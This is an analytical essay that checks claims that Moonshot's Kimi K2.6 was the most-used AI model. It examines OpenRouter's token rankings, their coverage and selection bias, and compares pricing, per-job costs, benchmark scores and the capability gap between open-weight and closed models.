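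K2.6's rise was not necessarily the cause of that, although the timing was close. Chinese models had already led from early March until 12 April. They lost the lead the following week and had not regained it when K2.6 came first. In the 28 April ranking, the American models in the top nine totalled 4.98 trillion tokens and the Chinese ones, including K2.6, totalled 4.66 trillion.

The run began as Tencent's free Hy3 Preview rose quickly in the ranking, and DeepSeek's new V4 models arrived at about the same time. By 12 May, the same sum was 7.8 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 3.9 trillion for American ones. Hy3 Preview accounted for about half of the difference, so the Chinese lead no longer depended on it. K2.6 contributed to the run, but on these figures it could not have started it alone.

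The press totals count only nine models. OpenRouter's main chart names the nine most-used models and groups the rest together, and reporters evidently work from that chart. For the week of 13 to 19 April, Coinlive gave a Chinese total of 4.441 trillion tokens, exactly the sum of its figures for the four Chinese models in the top nine. Together with the American total of 4.908 trillion, that covers 45 percent of the platform's traffic. The two countries were less than half a trillion tokens apart, and the other 11 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine, so these totals don't show which country's models were ahead that week.

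Later reports use the same method, though not always explicitly. Chu writes that Chinese models "accounted for" 86.74 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October. The five Chinese models at the top of the ranking total 81.8 trillion. That leaves 4.9 trillion, which would fit one more Chinese model just behind Claude Opus 5.5, eighth with 5.02 trillion. So this total also seems to stop at ninth place, and the true Chinese total must have been higher.

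A sum of nine models can also change sharply when a model slips from ninth place to tenth, because its tokens are no longer counted. That can produce a fall like the one in the week to 22 November, when the Chinese total dropped by 6.7 percent even though DeepSeek's leading model grew by 16 percent and the platform as a whole by 8.2 percent. Anonymous test models also complicate the count, because nobody can assign them to a country until their developers come forward. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro spent its first week on OpenRouter in March under the name Hunter Alpha, and many developers took it for a DeepSeek model.

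Still, the Chinese lead eventually exceeded all the usage left out of the comparison. In the week of 7 to 13 September, Chinese models in the top nine led American ones by 39 trillion tokens, but 44 trillion went to models outside the comparison, so American models could in theory have been ahead. In the October week that Chu reported, the lead was 67.8 trillion tokens and the uncounted usage was 66.3 trillion. In the week to 22 November, the lead was 92 trillion and the uncounted usage was 80 trillion. In those last two weeks, Chinese models were ahead on OpenRouter even if every uncounted token went to an American model.

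## Whether the ranking shows what the world uses

Most of the world's AI use never passes through OpenRouter, so K2.6 could lead there and still be a minor model elsewhere. Demarais's opening in Foreign Policy does not allow for this, and tells readers who would name ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the most popular AI that they are "all wrong." According to the figures that companies and governments have published, those readers were much closer to the truth than Demarais was.

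### Requests and people

"Most used" can mean that a model processes the most tokens, answers the most requests, serves the most people or takes in the most money. K2.6 led OpenRouter in tokens, but the other measures can rank models differently. Agents send most of the platform's tokens but make a minority of its requests, and OpenRouter says they accounted for 54 percent of spending in November 2026.

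K2.6 ranked first with 1.88 trillion tokens, but that total doesn't show how many requests the model handled. At the average request lengths of October 2026, about 22 million requests from agents would reach it, as would about 540 million from people. (Agent requests grew longer during the year, so the agent figure would have been higher in April.) Some analysts therefore prefer to count requests. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, did so when it assessed how far AI models had spread, and cited 97.5 million requests in four weeks, according to OpenRouter.

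K2.6 is much further behind when measured by number of users. Google's Gemini app had gained 350 million monthly users in a year to pass a billion by October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), so it had around 650 million the autumn before and presumably more by April. OpenRouter claimed 8 million users across all its models in May.

This comparison somewhat understates OpenRouter's reach, because a start-up that builds an app on K2.6 counts as one customer even if a million people use the app. But to match Gemini's 650 million users, each of OpenRouter's 8 million users would have needed about 80 users of their own, all on K2.6. Moonshot's Kimi app also has users, but it would need hundreds of millions to close the gap.

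### OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens

Nobody publishes a token count for the whole world, so any estimate has to start from the few large totals that exist. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), from the company's developer conference in May, gives more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products and services. (A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.) That is about 107 trillion a day. For China as a whole, TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) gives 140 trillion a day by March. OpenRouter's customers used 20.6 trillion tokens in the week of 13 to 19 April, or 2.9 trillion a day. Set against those two totals alone, that comes to:

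2.9 ÷ (107 + 140) = 0.012, or 1.2 percent

Using the 27 trillion tokens from a busier week in early April gives 1.6 percent. People often estimate that OpenRouter handles 1 to 2 percent of world use, presumably from a similar calculation, since nobody has measured the total. For spring 2026 that estimate is, if anything, too high, because the total used here omits everything processed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and by every company outside China that runs models on its own servers.

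The percentage also goes out of date quickly. Menlo Ventures' *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* put OpenRouter's pace around June at about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a year, which works out to 4.1 trillion a day. *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (Asplund, 2026) gives more than 3 trillion a day for about the same time. In the last full week of November, OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens, or about 36 trillion a day. China's use had passed 500 trillion a day by June, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). The table repeats the calculation for three dates, using tokens per day.

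| Date | OpenRouter | Google | China | OpenRouter as a percentage of Google plus China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 2.9–3.9 trillion | 107 trillion (May) | 140 trillion (March) | 1.2–1.6% |
| June 2026 | 4.1 trillion | 107 trillion (May) | 500 trillion | 0.7% |
| Late November 2026 | 36 trillion | 107 trillion (May) | 500 trillion (June) | 5.9% |

The last percentage is too high because it compares OpenRouter's November traffic with totals from May and June. Newer totals are hard to find. *从1000亿到500万亿* (Li, 2026) reports that a supercomputing conference in Beijing was still using China's June figure in mid-November.

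China's totals also need caution. They imply that daily use grew by more than 250 percent in three months, from 140 to 500 trillion tokens. On 24 June the premier, Li Qiang, said only that Chinese models had passed 100 trillion a day by the end of May, according to Xinhua's *China's AI sector sees "explosive growth"* (2026). This doesn't contradict the larger number, but it would be an odd figure to choose for a speech about explosive growth if the real one was several times higher. The two counts may cover different things, such as all AI use in China and the use of Chinese models. If the 500 trillion is too high, OpenRouter's share in June and November was larger than the table shows.

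Even allowing for this uncertainty, the claim about K2.6 is not credible. In its winning week the model processed about 0.27 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, while Google processed roughly 400 times as much across its many models and products. People also used K2.6 through Moonshot's app, Moonshot's API and other hosts. But even if Google's busiest model handled only a tenth of the company's tokens, K2.6 would have needed about 39 times as much use outside OpenRouter as on it to match that model. K2.6 may well have been used more outside OpenRouter than on it, but 39 times as much use a week after release would be extraordinary.

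OpenRouter looks much bigger when it is compared only with what developers buy through APIs. Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter, put OpenRouter's volume at 15 to 30 percent of Google's, but it is only about 4 percent of Google's published total. Google's model APIs alone handled roughly 19 billion tokens a minute in May, or about 10 quadrillion a year. OpenRouter's 1.5 quadrillion is 15 percent of that, the low end of Menlo Ventures' range, so the firm was probably comparing only API traffic.

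Rijo reports that Google's API traffic had risen to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October, which is about 320 trillion a week. OpenRouter processed 172 trillion in the week of 5 to 11 October, more than half of Google's API traffic, up from roughly a seventh about five months earlier. The ranking is therefore a better guide to the API market now than when Demarais wrote about it, but K2.6 came first when OpenRouter was still small.

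Some coverage treats OpenRouter's total as the worldwide total. Chu wrote in Global Times that AI models worldwide processed 172 trillion tokens in that October week. Google alone was processing more than four times as many tokens per week in May.

### Who buys through OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers are not a random sample of the world's AI users, because their choice to use it depends partly on which models they want. If they were a random sample, OpenRouter's small share would not matter much, since even a poll of a thousand voters can represent a whole electorate.

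A bank that has settled on Claude or Gemini gains little from an intermediary such as OpenRouter. It can sign a contract with the developer or with a cloud company it already uses. If it spends a million dollars a month, OpenRouter's standard fee of 5.5 percent would add $55,000 a month. More than 375 customers of Google's cloud service each processed over a trillion tokens in the year to May 2026. Together they processed more than 375 trillion, while all of OpenRouter's customers used 127 trillion between December 2024 and November 2025. The periods only partly overlap, and OpenRouter was growing fast. None of what those customers bought directly from Google appears in OpenRouter's ranking.

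Few developers who want K2.6 can run a model of that size themselves. They can buy access from Moonshot, but they may not want to send data to a company in Beijing or open an account with an unfamiliar host. OpenRouter lets them avoid both. Open-weight models therefore probably make up a larger share of OpenRouter's traffic than of the world's.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. If open-weight models had 20 percent of all tokens worldwide, and their users were ten times as likely as users of closed models to buy through OpenRouter, the platform would process 200 open-weight tokens for every 80 closed-model tokens, giving open-weight models 71 percent of the total. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz puts their actual share on OpenRouter at 69.1 percent of the tokens that could be assigned to either group, but also writes that open models are still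 only "a fraction of overall inference".

The ranking also misses some use of open-weight models. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, on the blog of the software company Mozilla.ai, questions a finding from OpenRouter's data that small models were losing ground. The post points out that developers design models with fewer than 15 billion parameters to run efficiently. People can run these on their own machines, where OpenRouter cannot count them. It also cannot count the use of larger models on a company's own servers, or use inside Chinese apps. So the ranking could understate China's position in some parts of the market even while it overstates the role of open-weight models among paying API customers.

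Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that several software companies besides OpenRouter had built model routing into their products by summer 2026, including Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, and Cursor, which makes a programming tool. A developer who already uses one of these products has less reason to open an OpenRouter account.

OpenRouter used to make a stronger claim for its data. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens and called them "a representative cross-section" of how developers and end users use language models. Its authors worked for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They based the claim on the platform's global scale and diversity, but scale does not correct for selection bias. If large customers of closed models don't use OpenRouter, collecting more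 tokens from everyone else will still leave them out of the data.

Aubakirova and colleagues were struck by the "outsized popularity" of creative roleplay, in which the model plays a character. That might be how people everywhere use AI, or it might equally reflect who used OpenRouter in 2025. The evidence on tasks is also thinner than the 100 trillion tokens suggest. OpenRouter sorted a sample of about 0.25 percent of prompts by topic, using no more than the first 1,000 characters of each, and included only customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. In its more careful study for 2026, the company acknowledges that OpenRouter "isn't the whole market".

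### Billing addresses

Demarais's argument is mainly about the Global South, so it matters where OpenRouter's customers are. Aubakirova and colleagues reported that more than half of the platform's use came from outside the United States. They used each account's billing location to determine its country because they considered locations based on internet addresses too imprecise and often hidden.

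A billing address shows who pays for the model, who is often not the person using it. If a programmer in Nairobi works for a company with an American credit card, the study counts the tokens as American. A multinational with staff in ten countries might have one account and appear in only one of them. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge both problems but still prefer billing data as the most stable indicator they had, which is reasonable for comparing continents.

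Apps also obscure where a model is used. If a company in Singapore builds a tutoring service on K2.6 and sells it to schools in Indonesia, the billing address is in Singapore and OpenRouter never learns where the pupils are. This error could strengthen or weaken Demarais's argument, because an account in a rich country may serve users in a poor one, and an account in a developing country may belong to an outsourcing firm working for clients in London. The weekly ranking doesn't show customers' countries at all, so K2.6's first place is no evidence that the model was popular in Africa or Latin America.

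### Where the money goes

Most of the tokens on OpenRouter go through open-weight models, but most of the money goes to closed ones. In the week of 9 November 2026, open-weight models had 73 percent of the tokens. Closed models take nearly three quarters of all spending, according to OpenRouter. If closed models have 27 percent of the tokens and 75 percent of the money, the average price of a token in each group, relative to the platform's average, is:

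- closed: 75 ÷ 27 = 2.78
- open-weight: 25 ÷ 73 = 0.34

A closed-model token therefore cost customers about eight times as much on average as an open-weight token (2.78 divided by 0.34). If "nearly" three quarters means 74 percent, the ratio is 7.7. The ratio compares what customers bought, so it doesn't show what the same job would cost on both kinds of model. Customers may, for example, give closed models harder work with longer answers, and output costs far more than input. Free offers also lower the open-weight average. In the ranking for the week to 7 December, a free version of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra placed ninth on OpenRouter, with 4.56 trillion tokens.

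The gap between share of tokens and share of spending existed before K2.6's release. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), a snapshot from 14 April, puts Anthropic at 12.3 percent of tokens and an estimated 46.3 percent of spending. The estimate multiplies each company's tokens by the average price of its models, so it is less precise than OpenRouter's own accounts.

K2.6 almost certainly did not lead in customer spending, even in the week it led in tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 processed 1.17 trillion tokens that week, and by the prices in Huanqiu's summary, its output cost at least six times as much per token as K2.6's. If that ratio held for all tokens, customers spent about 3.7 times as much on Opus as on K2.6. Spending on the two would be equal only if the ratio were 1.6.

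An outside estimate for late November supports the same conclusion but also shows how uncertain such estimates are. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) ranks the companies whose servers answer the requests. OpenAI is fifth by tokens, with 4.9 percent, and first by billings, with an estimated $6.66 million a day. The order is plausible, but the amount looks much too high. In the week of 9 November, OpenRouter processed 182 trillion tokens, and agent use cost an average of $0.12 per million tokens. Agents accounted for 79 percent of the tokens and 54 percent of the spending, which implies that all customers together spent about $4.6 million a day. OpenAI alone could not have received $6.66 million a day in late November unless total spending had risen sharply by then.

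Spending on OpenRouter has also grown much more slowly than token use. Between early January and late November 2026, paid tokens increased 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold, as the average price per token fell by 84 percent. Agents account for much of the price drop. The average price of tokens used by agents fell from $1.00 per million in early January to $0.12 by November, while the price of tokens used by people fell from $0.82 to $0.41.

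The low share of spending is consistent with Demarais's argument that cheap models will spread because they are cheap, since a model that does a job for an eighth of the price will naturally take a small share of the spending. It is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks that Chinese companies are winning the market as a business. Yicai Global concludes that Chinese models have entered users' workflows but that foreign rivals remain highly competitive when customers pay for high-value tasks. If so, developers are dividing their work between Chinese and foreign models, and may be giving the least important tasks to the model that leads in tokens.

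### What the ranking is good for

OpenRouter's ranking has gaps, but it allows comparisons between models that the larger totals don't. Google announced its total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in a keynote, without a breakdown by model that outsiders could check. OpenRouter publishes daily figures for competing companies' models, all counted the same way, and anyone with an account can download the figures for each day's 50 most-used models. According to OpenRouter, economists at MIT and Boston University have used such data to study how customers substitute one model for another and how many models they use at once. The data suit this research because it is about OpenRouter's own customers, who don't need to represent everyone else.

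Tunguz grants that OpenRouter is not the whole AI economy, but argues that it is close to the "API frontier", where developers can switch models quickly and compare price and performance every day. By contrast, a company with a three-year cloud contract may use whatever model comes with it. In late April, OpenRouter's customers could choose from hundreds of models, including the best American ones, and they put more tokens through K2.6 than through any other. This is good evidence that K2.6 was competitive for token-heavy work at the price its hosts charged.

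The ranking can also show changes early, though people have misjudged how long they would last. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models gained use after major releases, including the first Kimi K2, and kept it beyond the first weeks. They took this as a sign that people were using the models for regular work and not just testing them. Open-weight models had about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and the paper described the market as having reached an "equilibrium" at roughly 30 percent, but within a year the share was 73 percent.

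The kind of users OpenRouter attracts cannot easily explain that rise on its own, since the platform attracted users of open-weight models in 2025 too. But its users may have changed, because it processed 39 times as many tokens in the week of 9 November 2026 as in the same week a year earlier. Closed-model traffic rose 13-fold, from about 3.7 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to about 49 trillion in that November week. Open-weight traffic rose nearly 80-fold, from 1.7 trillion to 133 trillion. Some developers surely moved work from Claude or GPT to a Chinese model, but most of the open-weight traffic must have been new to OpenRouter.

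## Why Kimi K2.6 was cheap and how good it was

Moonshot charged about a fifth as much for K2.6's input as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.7's, and about a sixth as much for output. K2.6 was cheaper partly because of how Moonshot built it and partly because anyone with enough chips can sell access to it. On a typical agent job, the saving was smaller than you would expect from these prices, and OpenAI had a small model that would have processed the same number of tokens for less than K2.6.

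### A sparse model in a compact format

A host's main expense is time on its chips, and K2.6 saves chip time by using few of its parameters for each token, as the dimensions published by Moonshot AI show. One of its experts is three grids of numbers, each 7,168 by 2,048, which makes about 44 million parameters. Sixty of the model's 61 layers contain experts, and each of these layers stores 385 of them and uses 9 for a token:

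- stored: 385 × 60 × 44 million ≈ 1,016 billion parameters
- used for one token: 9 × 60 × 44 million ≈ 24 billion parameters

Including the parts that run for every token, such as the attention mechanism that relates words to each other, the model uses 32 billion parameters for each token. A model of the same size without experts would need about 30 times as much arithmetic per token.

The design doesn't save memory, though. A host with thousands of customers uses most of that memory, because their combined requests draw on most of the experts. A firm that runs K2.6 for 30 employees needs the same amount and leaves most of it idle. This is one reason K2.6 can be expensive to run on your own hardware even when it is cheap to rent.

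Moonshot also reduced the memory K2.6 needs. It trained the model to work with four-bit numbers, a quarter of the size of the 16-bit numbers developers commonly use, according to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The attention mechanism compresses what the model keeps about earlier text, so the host can fit more jobs on each machine. This helps most with agents, because their contexts are long.

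Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the size or design of their models, which may well use the same techniques. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the price difference comes from engineering.

### Hosts without a training bill

Companies that host K2.6 all run the same weights, so they compete largely on price, speed and reliability. On 29 April, nine days after the release, K2.6 was available for $0.745 per million input tokens and $3.50 per million output tokens, according to Price Per Token's *Kimi K2.6 API Pricing 2026* (2026), while Moonshot charged $0.95 and $4. By September, OpenRouter listed 13 offers below Moonshot's price, seven that matched it and one above. The lowest was $0.58 for input and $2.44 for output.

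The licence for K3, Moonshot's next model, requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. On the day the weights came out in July, Willison found that most of the seven hosts on OpenRouter charged exactly what Moonshot did. This rough comparison suggests that K2.6's looser licence helped push its price down, but K3's hosts had had little time to compete on price when Willison checked.

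The hosts also have no training costs to recover, because they download the finished model and pay Moonshot nothing. Ameya Kanitkar of the AI measurement company Larridin told Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, that their only important costs are "GPUs and energy". Anthropic's prices also have to cover research, as do Moonshot's, which may be why most other hosts charged less for the model than Moonshot did.

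The evidence that Chinese companies sell at a loss is weaker. Gordon reports that they accept lower profit margins to gain market share, and that they also benefit from cheap electricity and cheap local chips. Moonshot may accept lower margins too, but it doesn't publish its margin on K2.6, and the other hosts' prices make a large subsidy unlikely. Most of those hosts charged less than Moonshot five months after the release, though they have little reason to lose money to increase Moonshot's market share. A few may have been using temporary discounts to attract customers. Cheap Chinese electricity also can't explain a low price from a host whose servers are in America.

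Some Chinese developers have since raised their prices. DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3-fold and 4.6-fold on 16 August, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the maker of the Firefox browser. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, nearly four times as much as for K2.6. The old prices may have been too low to last, or the companies may have found they could charge more. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, surely also costs more to run.

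### List prices in spring 2026

The table shows prices per million tokens from Kimi's developer platform, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Opus price for cached input comes from Price Per Token's *Claude Opus 4.7 API Pricing 2026* (2026). The numbers in brackets are multiples of K2.6's price.

| | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.16 | $0.50 (3.1×) | $0.50 (3.1×) |
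| Fresh input | $0.95 | $5 (5.3×) | $5 (5.3×) |
| Output | $4 | $25 (6.3×) | $30 (7.5×) |

Demarais's "six to eight times" is correct for output prices, the only ones the Chinese summary of the essay gives. It is too high for input prices, and input makes up nearly all of an agent's tokens.

The price gap also depends on when one compares. When K2.6 came out, OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.4, cost $2.50 for input and $15 for output, which was 3.75 times K2.6's output price. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at double the price. Customers' costs did not quite double, because GPT-5.5 gave shorter answers to long inputs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* bases that range on OpenRouter's usage logs. Still, a good part of the gap that Demarais described in May arose because OpenAI had become more expensive.

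Some American models were cheap too. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 for fresh input, $0.075 for cached input and $4.50 for output, so only its output cost more than K2.6's. K2.6 also wasn't especially cheap for an open-weight model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares models, later put the median price of large open-weight models at $0.53 for input and $2.10 for output.

### What one agent job costs

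A job the size of OpenCode's average K2.6 session, with 91 percent of its input cached and 1 percent of its tokens as output, would cost:

| | Tokens | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 2,430,000 | $0.39 | $1.22 | $1.22 | $0.18 |
| Fresh input | 240,000 | $0.23 | $1.20 | $1.20 | $0.18 |
| Output | 30,000 | $0.12 | $0.75 | $0.90 | $0.14 |
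| Total | 2,700,000 | $0.74 | $3.17 | $3.32 | $0.50 |

(The sums leave out any fee for storing text in the cache.)

Opus 4.7 would cost 4.3 times as much as K2.6, and GPT-5.5 4.5 times as much. These ratios are lower than those for output alone because Anthropic and OpenAI charge a tenth of their normal input price for cached text, while Moonshot charges a sixth. K2.6's price advantage therefore shrinks as an agent rereads more cached text.

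GPT-5.4 mini would be the cheapest of the four models if it needed the same number of tokens as the others. The claim that American models cost too much for developing countries holds for the flagships but not for OpenAI's whole range.

The same job on K2.6 would also cost more or less depending on the host, from $0.38 to $1.30 at the September prices on OpenRouter. One host charged less than Moonshot for input ($0.70) and output ($3.50), but it charged $0.35 for cached input, and the job would cost $1.12 there, about 50% more than at Moonshot.

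The comparison with Opus should be adjusted in K2.6's favour because Opus 4.7 splits text into more tokens than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic gives a range of 1.0 to 1.35 times as many, and Jellyfish Research's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* mentions measurements as high as 1.46. If K2.6 splits text about as finely as Opus 4.6, the same job on Opus 4.7 could cost up to $4.27 at Anthropic's upper figure, or 5.8 times as much as on K2.6.

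### More tokens, more attempts

All this assumes that both models finish the job at the first attempt with the same number of tokens. If a model succeeds in only some of its attempts, and someone simply runs it again after each failure, then on average:

cost of a finished job = cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

The next table uses invented success rates to show how quickly the ratio changes. The last row adds the cost of a person checking each attempt for five minutes, at $60 an hour.

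| Assumption | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus ÷ K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always succeed | $0.74 | $3.17 | 4.3 |
| K2.6 needs twice the tokens | $1.47 | $3.17 | 2.1 |
| K2.6 succeeds 60% of the time, Opus 90% | $1.23 | $3.52 | 2.9 |
| Both of these | $2.46 | $3.52 | 1.4 |
| 60% and 90%, plus $5 of checking per attempt | $9.56 | $9.07 | 0.95 |

On token costs alone, K2.6 can fail very often and still be cheaper than Opus. If Opus succeeds 90 percent of the time, K2.6 breaks even at 21 percent. This changes when a person has to check the work, because each check costs the same whichever model did the work. If K2.6 succeeds 60 percent of the time and Opus 90 percent, Opus becomes cheaper once each check takes more than about four minutes. So K2.6 is the better buy for work that a program can check, such as code with tests, but not for a legal memo, which a person has to read.

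K2.6 used more tokens than GPT-5.4, which reduced its price advantage. It wrote about 160 million reasoning tokens to complete the tests that Artificial Analysis (2026) runs on new models, while GPT-5.4 used about 110 million and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-priced model, used about 190 million. At list prices, those tokens cost $640 for K2.6 and $1,650 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was therefore 2.6 times as expensive to run on the tests, although its price per token was 3.75 times as high.

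By summer there were also estimates of cost per task. An Artificial Analysis chart that Willison reproduces shows K2.6 costing about ten times as much as DeepSeek's new V4 Flash 0731, or roughly $0.28 against $0.028. In July, Artificial Analysis gave $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. On these figures, the American flagships cost about four to six times as much as K2.6, which is close to the result for the agent job. But the figures average over all tasks attempted, whether or not the model solved them. K2.6 was also expensive compared with V4 Flash 0731, which scored about as well or better.

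The best evidence on cost per solved task concerns a different Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026), the US government's evaluation centre, compared it with GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both could do. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model of similar ability that did not cost much more per token. The Chinese price advantage over the closest American equivalent was therefore modest.

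### K2.6's test results

At its release, K2.6 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. That was the highest score of any open-weight model and three points below the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. GPT-5.5 later scored 60. Huanqiu's summary of the essay is too generous in putting K2.6 level with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, since it was close to Opus 4.7 but clearly behind GPT-5.5.

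The research group Epoch AI (2026) found much the same with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. K2.6 scored 151.6, Opus 4.7 156.2 and GPT-5.5 158.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind the best closed models on this measure. It scored slightly above Gemini 3 Flash (150.9) and slightly below Claude Sonnet 4.6 (152.6). Anthropic charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for its Sonnet models, so K2.6 was roughly as capable as Sonnet at between a quarter and a third of the price.

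Arena, a website where people compare two models' work without knowing which model made which, ranked K2.6 sixth of 67 for web development on 26 April, according to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*. K2.6 had an Elo score of 1,529, and Opus 4.7 had the highest score among the models the article names, 1,565. That 36-point gap means voters would prefer K2.6's page to Opus 4.7's about 45 percent of the time. Another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.1 from Z.ai, was slightly ahead of K2.6 with 1,534.

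K2.6 was also less likely to make things up than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 39 percent, down from 65 percent for K2.5 and close to Opus 4.7's 36 percent. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the rate is the share where it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The questions are hard, and K2.6 got 33 percent of them right. Out of 100 questions, it would answer 33 correctly and 26 wrongly, and decline 41, so about 44 percent of the answers it gave were wrong.

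### Where it was good enough

Moonshot AI's own results suggest that K2.6 did best when it could use tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it scored 54.0 percent with tools such as web search, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without tools it scored 34.7 percent, behind the other three, which scored between 39.8 and 44.4 percent. It also scored 58.6 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, the highest of the four.

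K2.6 was weaker on longer professional work. On APEX-Agents, it completed 27.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 32 to 33 percent for the three American models. Its weakness was much larger on a later, harder test, a private Artificial Analysis evaluation of long office tasks. Willison reports that K2.6 was 732 Elo points behind Kimi K3 there, so it would win fewer than 2 in 100 comparisons with K3.

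Reliability was a problem too. Claw Eval, an agent test, gives each model three attempts at every task. K2.6 succeeded at least once on 80.9 percent of the tasks and all three times on 62.3 percent. For Opus 4.6 the figures were 82.4 and 70.4. The two models could do nearly the same tasks, but Opus did them more consistently, which matters a great deal if nobody checks the result. (K2.6 was more consistent than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though.)

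K2.6 has some limits unrelated to intelligence. GPT-5.5 accepts about a million tokens at once, four times as many as K2.6, so a very large set of documents may fit in GPT-5.5 but not in K2.6. K2.6 can also be slow to respond. In reasoning mode on Moonshot's API, it took 72 seconds to start its answer, while the median for similar open-weight models was under 19 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis. That delay is acceptable for an agent that works overnight, but a customer in a chat window will notice it.

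"Good enough for most use cases" therefore fairly describes Kimi K2.6 if most use cases are routine programming, web pages, and jobs that use tools and have a clear check at the end. DoorDash, the American delivery company, uses Kimi this way, for "lower-level work", its technology chief told Gordon. The phrase is much less convincing for long, expert work that is hard to check.

### The capability gap by December 2026

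Whether K2.6's successors stay good enough depends on the capability gap between closed and open-weight models. Researchers usually express this gap as the time since a closed model first matched today's best open-weight model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that open-weight models were about three months behind the leading models on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Raschka also notes that the laboratories may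 have had private models at this level earlier.

The gap is longer in cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

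Mozilla uses a different method and estimates a lag of 4.4 months. It relies on data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If the best closed model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open-weight model does the same with tasks of about 7 hours.

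The longest recent estimate of the gap comes from CAISI, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in the spring. CAISI estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves and how hard they are. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

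| Source | Date (2026) | Open-weight model | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 1 May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | 29 May | Best available since January | Overall index | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Several | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | 16 October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
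| Raschka | 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall index | 3 months |

The estimates in the table use different methods, so they don't show that the gap fell from eight months to three. Repeat measurements by the same organization don't show a consistent trend either. AISI's gap shrank, while Epoch AI's overall average rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI also found it fairly close to GPT-5.5 on public benchmarks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a gap of four to six months on public tests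 and eight to ten on private ones.

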